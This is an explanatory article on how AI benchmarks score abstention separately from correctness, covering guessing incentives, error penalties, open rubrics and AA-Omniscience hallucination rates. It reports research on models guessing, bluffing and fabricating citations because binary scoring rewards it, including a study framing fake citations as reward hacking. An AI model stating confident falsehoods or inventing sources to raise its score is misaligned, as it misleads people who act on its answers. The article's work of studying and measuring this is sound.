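# How abstention and the rejection of wrong answers are scored separately from correctness in AI evaluation

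## Why a right-or-wrong score rewards guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce one headline number. That number is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Leaderboards rank models by it, and companies quote it when they release a new model.

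A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or give no answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Accuracy counts only the right answers, so a confident falsehood and an honest admission of ignorance both score zero. This hardly matters in a quiz, but it matters to someone who will act on the answer, because a wrong answer that looks right can do more harm than no answer.

### Abstaining and rejecting

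Abstention means declining to answer, while rejection means declaring that an answer, option, claim, premise or design is wrong or impossible. The two can sound alike in conversation, but they require different knowledge. A model that replies "I don't know" when a user asks for a stranger's birthday is abstaining because it hasn't learned the date, even though the date exists and somebody else could supply it.

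Now take a multiple-choice question that asks for the planet closest to the Sun and offers Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter. All four are distractors, the test-writer's term for wrong options that look plausible. The correct reply is "none of these is right", and being unsure is not enough to get there: the model has to know that Mercury is missing, or know enough about each option to rule it out. Or ask in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. The correct reply is that the question has no answer, since he won only one. A model that says so has rejected the premise, and its statement is a claim about the world which can itself be true or false. (Refusing a harmful request, such as one for a weapon recipe, follows from a safety policy and not from doubt about the answer, and is a different matter.)

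A false alarm is an abstention or a rejection on an item that has a valid answer. It leaves the user without an answer, but it does not always reflect bad judgment. A model with a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly may do well to abstain.

Two further measures make abstention visible. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. Selective accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model chose to answer. Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions, all of which have valid answers:

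| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| No answer | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Coverage | 100% | 65% |
| Selective accuracy | 60% | 85% |

A's accuracy is five points higher than B's, but when B answers, it is right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for A. A's five extra correct answers come with thirty extra wrong ones. Someone who can easily check every answer might still prefer A, but it would be an unwise choice for anyone who can't, and the accuracy score alone doesn't show this.

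### Why a guess never scores worse

B could improve its accuracy without learning anything, simply by guessing on the 35 questions it left blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article in *Nature*, prove that this holds for any model in any state of uncertainty. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.)

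The proof defines a grader as binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives 0 to every abstention, and gives 1 to at least one possible response. The model is told these rules but not which responses score 1. Its beliefs can be written as a probability that each candidate answer is right.

A model that abstains always scores 0. If it gives an answer *r*, it scores 1 when *r* is right and 0 when *r* is wrong, so its expected score is the probability that *r* is right. That probability is never below 0, so no guess has a lower expected score than abstaining. The list of candidate answers is finite and at least one of them is right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, and at least one guess must have an expected score above 0. The response with the highest expected score is therefore never an abstention.

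Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this proof trivial in their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and it is. It is interesting because it assumes so little. It holds even when the model is almost certain that it does not know the answer. OpenAI's accompanying post, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for a person's birthday. If the model guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, and if it admits that it does not know, it has no chance. A search engine does not change the argument, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question. The result does require that a wrong answer score no lower than an abstention. If wrong answers lose points, or abstentions earn some, abstaining has a higher expected score than a sufficiently doubtful guess.

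A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*, so guessing on *n* such questions yields *n*/*k* correct answers on average. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on benchmark reform, applies this to two long-established tests, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). Both have four options, so a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns none. A model that can rule out two of the four options earns 0.5 points on average by guessing, so it gives up more when it abstains.

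If model B's test had four options per question, guessing blindly on the 35 questions it left blank would add 8.75 right answers and 26.25 wrong ones on average. Its expected accuracy would rise from 55% to almost 64%, while its wrong answers would climb from 10 to about 36. B would need only six correct guesses to overtake A on the leaderboard, and it would get at least six about nine times in ten.

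By the same arithmetic, guessing inflates scores in general. If a model knows a fraction *K* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy on a test with *k* options per question is *K* + (1 − *K*)/*k*. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test will score about 62.5%.

Guesses are less likely to be right on open-ended questions. Ravikumar considers GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers, and HumanEval, where a model writes a short program that must pass a set of tests. A random number or program has almost no chance of being correct, so guessing helps only a model that has some idea of the answer, though a wrong guess still scores no lower than no answer.

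### What the popular benchmarks count

To see how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Five came from the Capabilities board of HELM, a large evaluation project. Three more came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of openly available models, which also used three of HELM's five. The other two, which have their own leaderboards, were SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

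The table in the 2025 preprint lists nine of the ten benchmarks as giving no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, a graduate-level science test, counts correct choices and has no option for abstaining. SWE-bench counts repairs that pass the software's own tests, so a repair that breaks something and a note saying "I could not find the cause" both count as failures.

The exception is WildBench, which takes requests from real user chats and has another language model mark each response from 1 to 10. The marking instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, which can include factual errors and hallucinations. Read literally, this means a partly invented answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the instructions and do not report marks given to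 actual abstentions.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for prominence. That suits the question of which scores developers try to raise, but other benchmarks may still measure abstention. HELM contains hundreds of tests outside its main leaderboard, and some of them reward a model for not guessing. In one of these, a test of social bias called BBQ, the model reads about two people near a crime, with no evidence against either, and is asked who did it. The correct option is that one cannot tell.

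Alongside accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object that this is no substitute for counting wrong answers, since a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error. They also point out that several of these tests use a language model as the marker, which rewards bluffing even more because such markers sometimes accept long, wrong answers as correct.

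### Two models on the same questions

The imaginary models A and B have real counterparts in two of OpenAI's smaller models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, and sorted every response into right, wrong or no answer. OpenAI had published a similar comparison in 2025, from a separate run.

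| Run and model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues: o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Kalai and colleagues: GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| OpenAI: o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The last column is calculated by dividing values in the others. In both runs the older model has higher accuracy but also gives far more wrong answers, 3.7 times as many in the first run and 2.9 times as many in the second. The figures vary between runs, especially GPT-5-mini's abstention rate, so a difference of a few points deserves little weight, but the gap in errors is much larger than that.

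Another result shows that o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, so most of its earlier abstentions had been on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

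### How a score gets into a model

A leaderboard's scoring rule changes how models behave only if people build or choose models based on their scores. This happens in two ways.

Right-or-wrong scores encourage guessing partly through selection. Developers try many versions of a model, with different data, designs and training methods, and keep those that do well on the tests they watch. They will tend to discard a change that makes a model withhold doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues illustrated this problem with a simple safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers conflict. On SimpleQA, it reduced the errors of four leading models but also lowered the accuracy of all four, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. A team that judged the safeguard by accuracy would therefore reject it.

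The other way is more direct. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model is trained directly on the benchmark's scoring rule. Ravikumar describes the effect under GRPO, a widely used method that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group.

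Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gives one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". The right answer scores 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.125. Training makes the right answer more probable because it scored 0.875 above the average, and makes the wrong answers and the abstention less probable because they all scored 0.125 below it. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average of zero, so training has no basis for preferring the abstention to the wrong answers. Under this scheme, attempting an answer sometimes earns an above-average score, but abstaining never does.

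Some evidence suggests that the habit spreads beyond the training tasks. Ravikumar cites Yin and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on GSM8K's word problems, which involve no software tools. The model became more prone to tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that was not available. He also cites AbstentionBench, a set of abstention tests on which training for reasoning worsened performance by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

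Ravikumar distinguishes training from selection, which matters for any remedy. A benchmark affects training only where developers use its questions or scoring method as a reward. Changing the scoring rule on a public leaderboard would change which models look best, but it would not by itself change the private rewards a company uses in training or its decision about how cautious its finished product should be.

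### How much of the guessing comes from benchmarks

Under binary scoring, guessing provably gives a higher expected score than abstaining. Whether this explains why models guess is harder to establish, because other causes also encourage guessing, and one of them acts before any benchmark is involved.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains no errors. Their argument turns a model into a sorter of true from false. Mix valid statements and random errors half and half, classify as valid whatever the model finds sufficiently probable, and count the mistakes. The model's own rate of generating errors then obeys

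error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For the birthday of someone the text never mentions, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the ratio is tiny as well. The model also has no pattern to go by, its sorting is little better than a coin toss, and doubling a mistake rate near one half gives an error rate near 100%. A related theorem covers facts that appear in the text exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text do so, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

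Pretraining explains where a model's falsehoods come from, but a finished system need not state them. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database joined to a calculator, which never hallucinates because it answers the questions it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Later training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, and the model seems to have the information it would need. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced in the preprint, show that the model's probabilities closely matched its actual success rate after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues cite benchmarks as the reason later training has not eliminated hallucinations, though OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

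In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models before and after that later training. Naboulsi put 900 questions in law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of openly available models, from the raw pretrained stage onward, and checked whether the works they cited exist. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training (everything that follows pretraining) and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained versions than in the raw ones.

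The effect is large, and it makes pretraining alone an unlikely explanation for this kind of error, but it falls well short of showing that the scoring rule is the cause. Before collecting data, Naboulsi registered a prediction that the increase would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. A model that has learned to follow instructions will also produce citations because the user asked for them, even if bluffing was never rewarded. Naboulsi's own verdict on the scoring rule is "possibly, but not proven", and he notes that a proof would require changing the reward during training, which his study did not do.

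Human preferences may matter as much as benchmark scores. Developers commonly train models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey of how language models fail, says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn the same preference. The survey takes this from earlier work, so it is weak support for such an important claim. In a simulation by Naboulsi, an automatic judge that looked only at surface features of citations, and never at whether the cited works exist, preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, largely because it contained more citations. A rater who never checked citations would behave the same way, but it is not known how closely human raters resemble this judge.

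If users do dislike "I don't know", right-or-wrong scoring is not the only problem. A benchmark could drop it and still reward guesses if its judges found them more helpful. WildBench, for example, scores answers by how well they serve the user, and its rubric still appears to penalize abstention.

Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention by training for honesty, without any reform of the leaderboards. He replies that such training helps where a model can recognise its own uncertainty and probably fails where it is confident in a wrong answer, but he labels this a conjecture. GPT-5-mini is also hard to explain on a strong version of the incentive argument. Despite the incentive to guess, OpenAI, where three of the preprint's four authors worked, released a model that abstains on more than half of SimpleQA and scores somewhere between two and five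 points below its older one on accuracy.

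## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

A test can stop favouring guesses by deducting points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* is the error penalty. Ordinary accuracy is the case where *L* is zero. With any larger penalty, a guess is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to be right.

### When an answer is worth the risk

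Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. If the model gives that answer, it gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score only when *p* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, so the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The penalty for a given threshold is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

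A test can create the same incentive without deducting points by scoring a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. Answering then has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining always scores *t*, so, as before, answering is the better choice only when *p* exceeds *t*. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this is the penalty scheme on a different scale. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* changes the values 1, *t* and 0 to 1, 0 and −*L*.

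The rescaling changes the models' scores but not their ranking. Model A, which gave 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, scores 20 out of 100 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Model B, with 55 right, 10 wrong and 35 abstentions, scores 45. If wrong answers carry no penalty and each abstention earns half a point, the same answers give A 60 and B 72.5.

The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit C. K. Chow's 1970 pattern recognition article, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. By "reject," Chow means abstaining, where a machine declines to classify a pattern without claiming that any particular label is wrong.

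### The exam formula

Error penalties are also common in human exams. A well-known formula for multiple-choice papers is

score = *R* − *W*/(*k* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *k* the number of options per question. The penalty is 1/(*k* − 1), and putting that into *L*/(1 + *L*) gives a threshold of 1/*k*, which is exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. On a four-option paper a wrong answer costs a third of a point, so a blind guess gains 1/4 of a point on average and loses 3/4 × 1/3, also 1/4.

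The formula removes the points a model gains by guessing. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest averages 62.5 points. The formula subtracts 12.5, which leaves 50, the percentage of answers the model knew.

The formula is less good at separating knowledge from willingness to guess. A candidate who can rule out one of the four options has a one-in-three chance with the rest, and gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing. A cautious candidate who leaves such questions blank misses those points. The SAT, the American college-entrance test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question until 2016. Without a deduction, every candidate does best by answering everything, so cautious candidates have no reason to leave questions blank and lose marks.

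That is a reasonable trade-off for an exam board, because nobody acts on a candidate's answers. Even the exam formula is lenient for models, whose answers people do act on, because it makes answering worthwhile for a model with a 26% chance of being right on a four-option question. It also provides no penalty for open-ended questions, which have no fixed *k*.

### Where the ranking changes

The two imaginary models show how much depends on the penalty. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

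| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1/6 | 14% | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 |

A's thirty extra wrong answers cancel out its five extra right ones when the penalty *L* is 1/6. B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good. The break-even penalty is lower for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. In Kalai and colleagues' run, o4-mini gave 4.6 percentage points more right answers than GPT-5-mini but 56 points more wrong ones, so a penalty of about 1/12 is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

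Penalised scores need a baseline, and the natural one is a system that answers every question with "I don't know". It scores 0 whatever the penalty. At *L* = 3, model A falls 60 points below it, which means that a user facing those stakes would do better with no model at all. (If the test gives credit for abstaining, the baseline is *t* instead of 0. A score of 70% looks respectable until one learns that abstentions earned 75%.)

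A model beats this baseline exactly when its selective accuracy, *R*/(*R* + *W*), is above the threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*), because this condition is equivalent to *R* − *L* × *W* > 0. A is right 60% of the time when it answers, so it falls below the baseline once the penalty passes 1.5. B is right almost 85% of the time when it answers and stays above the baseline until the penalty reaches 5.5. At a penalty of 1, both OpenAI models score worse than a model that always abstains, with −56 for o4-mini and about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

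This evidence alone doesn't show that those two models are overconfident, since nobody had told them about a penalty. If a model has been told the penalty and answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, every answer raises its expected score. A clearly negative total on a long test then means that the model overestimated its chance of being right. A positive total doesn't show that a model can abstain when it should, because a model that answers every question on an easy test and gets 90% right will still score 80 at *L* = 1.

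### Telling the model the rules

Test-makers have traditionally applied penalties when adding up the scores. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For a penalty of 1, test-makers could tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. To measure ordinary accuracy, they could ask for a best guess, as in the test of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

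They tried this in February 2026 on the full SimpleQA set with four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check, a safeguard against hallucination that abstains when the model judges that its two answers conflict.

Each model was first given the questions with no mention of scoring. Kalai and colleagues then added a statement to the prompt that abstaining would earn a credit of 0, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. They used credits because they are easier to understand than penalties. A small trial with penalties gave similar results. In the table, each arrow points from a model's score per 100 questions without the safeguard to its score with the safeguard.

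| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the prompt states no rule, the two penalties apply to the same responses, so the two scores differ by the share of wrong answers. The safeguard cut that share from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, from 28% to 9% for Gemini, and from 30% to 20% for Claude. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raises every model's score, which reverses the result under accuracy even though the models aren't told about the penalty.

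Stating the rule has a separate effect, visible in the scores without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5 from 5 to 18 because the prompt explained the stakes. A prompt can also make a model answer more often. Claude had left about a third of the plain questions unanswered, and when the prompt asked for its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. This cut its deficit against GPT-5 from 12 points to 4, so much of the apparent difference in knowledge was a difference in caution.

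The gains of one or two points at *L* = 0 with the rule stated come from a different procedure. The original safeguard abstains, which cannot help when abstentions earn nothing, so for this condition Kalai and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers. The gains support the claim that a developer could adopt a two-answer procedure without losing accuracy, provided that the procedure adapts to the rule, but they do not show that the original safeguard preserves accuracy. Both procedures also need extra computation, which the experiment did not adjust for.

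At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard. The prompt told them to answer only if they were more than 75% (penalty 3) or 90% (penalty 9) likely to be right, but their answers were right less often than that. A system that always abstained would have scored higher than all four. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they responded to the instruction, but not enough. (Separate tests measure how faithfully models follow such rules.) The safeguard raised their scores at these penalties too.

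Kalai and colleagues caution that their experiment is not a controlled comparison of models, because they used default settings and tuned nothing. They also concede that questions without a stated scoring rule are more realistic, because chatbot users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone asking about a drug dose, for example, does not say how heavily to penalize an error. Models usually have to infer the stakes, and a model that adjusts well to a stated penalty may still misjudge them. Kalai and colleagues' three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987", which are often the most useful answers a well-informed person could give.

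### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a penalty for wrong answers on a public leaderboard in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models must answer from memory, without a search engine.

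The prompt instructs a model to say clearly when it does not know the answer, and adds that this is better than getting the answer wrong. It does not give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so the test falls between those that hide their scoring rule and those that state it in full.

Another language model then sorts each response into one of four groups. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as not attempted. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is

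100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and a partly correct answer is treated like an abstention. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a system that always abstains scores 0.

Jackson and colleagues treat hedging generously. In one of the examples they give the grading model, a model says it does not know who proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy but suggests two possible names, one of them right, and the response counts as not attempted. A wrong guess worded the same way would presumably not be penalized either, so a model could offer guesses without risk by hedging them.

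Of the first 36 models, only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came top with 4.8, and the always-abstain system would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their measure, although no real model came close to always abstaining, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. The fourth place could equally be read as a finding about the models, since 33 of them gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones on these questions. A user who thinks one wrong answer cancels one right answer would have gained nothing by asking them.

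### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, and this is the number that most often reaches the press. It is not the share of all answers that are false. It takes only the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share of those on which it stated something wrong instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

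Wrong answers as a share of all questions equal the rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly, which is 1 minus its accuracy. The table shows the result for four models from the first round. The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures, and the last leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right when it answers |
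|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of its test, reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate when the test launched, a third of GPT-5's. However, an answer from Haiku was no more likely to be correct than one from GPT-5. Haiku abstained much more often but also knew far less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

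A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate for the same reason. Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the test in April 2026, with 57%. The website Live in the Future reported its hallucination rate as 86%. If both figures are right, GPT-5.5 missed 43 of every 100 questions, answering 37 of them wrongly and abstaining or being partly correct on the other 6. Its net score would be about 20, far higher than any model's in the first round.

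GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 37%, or roughly two wrong answers for every three correct ones. The 37% is 86% of the 43% of questions that the model missed. Dividing 86 by 57 would not give a meaningful ratio, because the 86% is a share of the missed questions and the 57% is a share of all questions.

The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it should be read alongside accuracy. At the extremes, the rate alone can be very misleading. A model that answered 95 questions out of 100 correctly and the other five wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one with 10 right answers, 27 wrong ones and 63 abstentions would have a rate of 30%. A system that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0%, because the measure ignores false alarms. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate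 on Artificial Analysis's page in June 2026, at 1%.

### The standings in late 2026

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1. Press reports date the new version to November 2026, but the company's own version history lists it under October. The company cut the set to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result, and their scores are not comparable with those from the first version.

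At the start of November, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

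The published figures are enough to work out what lay behind two of the net scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 76% |

These two models are a real example of models A and B. Fable gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than the other, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the most accurate model on the list, yet its hallucination rate works out to nearly 70%.

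*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, takes Carbon's 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts. The breakdown suggests a more favorable reading, because Carbon falls short of 100 mainly by leaving many hard questions unanswered, and errors account for only a small part of the gap. The article's headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but that description fits Argon better on Artificial Analysis's figures.

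Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. Artificial Analysis's page gave Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, so the 4.2% may be Argon's. The 4.2% is also close to Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is a different measure from the hallucination rate. Voss also confuses the two measures for an earlier model, writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. Artificial Analysis's April page lists 22% as the hallucination rate of one version of that model, so the figure covers only the questions it did not get right.

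### Who should set the penalty

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a wrong answer should score less than an abstention, but they disagree about how large the penalty should be and who has the right to set it. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, for example, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't determine the size of the penalty, since 0.01 and 1,000 are both consistent with it.

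Artificial Analysis sets a fixed penalty of 1 for everyone, which is easy to explain and lets a leaderboard rank models by a single score. Anthropic uses the same penalty in the "net score" it reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty but not right for every purpose, since a model that is only 51% sure can still expect a higher score from answering than from abstaining. Making up the capacity of a lift could do far more harm than making up the expansion of an acronym, which may do none.

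Artificial Analysis has given reasons for setting the penalty both above and below 1. Its launch announcement argues that models should never make up factual information, though a failed attempt can be useful in other work, such as writing new software. The word "never" implies a penalty far above 1. Jackson and colleagues, worried that a system that always abstains ranks high, suggest that a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5.

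That change would affect the top of the current table. With a penalty of 0.5, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56, too close to rank from rounded figures. With no penalty, Fable wins clearly. With a penalty of 3, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. Whoever sets the penalty therefore strongly influences which company can claim the best model.

Artificial Analysis does not use the net score in its Intelligence Index, the overall ranking that gets most of the attention. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This weighting implicitly penalizes wrong answers, but the size of the penalty depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. For a model with 60 right answers out of 100, replacing one abstention with a wrong answer raises the hallucination rate by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points. For a model with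 20 right answers, it raises the rate by 1/80, half as much. The same mistake therefore lowers the more knowledgeable model's score by twice as much, which seems unlikely to match any user's interests.

Still, the Index gives some weight to abstention in a main ranking, as OpenAI has called for. OpenAI argues in its post that a few new supplementary tests are not enough while the widely used scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues would convert the existing benchmarks to open rubrics and run them at several penalties, so nobody has to find the one correct penalty. A good model would do well at all of them, guessing when the penalty for errors is low and abstaining when it is high.

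*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects to a more basic assumption, that an evaluation should consider only a model's single answer. It proposes examining how the model distributes probability across all possible responses, including abstention. The proposal depends on those probabilities being trustworthy. If they were, each user could apply their own threshold, and the test-maker would not need to choose one.

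A more modest remedy would be to publish the number of right, wrong and unanswered questions next to every score. Readers could then calculate the result for any penalty they chose, as in the examples above. But the counts come from a single set of instructions, so they do not show how many wrong answers the model would have withheld if the prompt had described higher stakes. Grok 4's rise from 2 to 22 points suggests that the difference can be large. Ordinary users do not describe the stakes either, so the model answers them with whatever confidence threshold the developer's training produced.

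## How often a model answers, and whether its confidence is a guide

The two imaginary models A and B may differ less than their scores suggest. A answered all 100 questions and got 40 wrong, while B answered 65 and got 10 wrong. Suppose someone removed A's 35 least confident answers. If 30 of those were wrong, A would be left with 55 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the same as B, and the models would differ only in their willingness to guess. If A's errors were spread evenly across confidence levels, the same cut would remove only 14 of them. A larger cut wouldn't help, because 40% of A's remaining answers would still be wrong, compared with about 15% of B's.

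Evaluators can tell these cases apart if the test collects a confidence for every answer. Anyone can then calculate how the model would have done at each level of caution, without fixing an error penalty in advance. The usual measure is selective risk, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, or 1 minus its selective accuracy. B's selective risk is about 15%.

### The risk-coverage curve

A model's ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, might be right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. A cautious user might accept only the top three, and a less cautious one might accept all ten.

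| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| All 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

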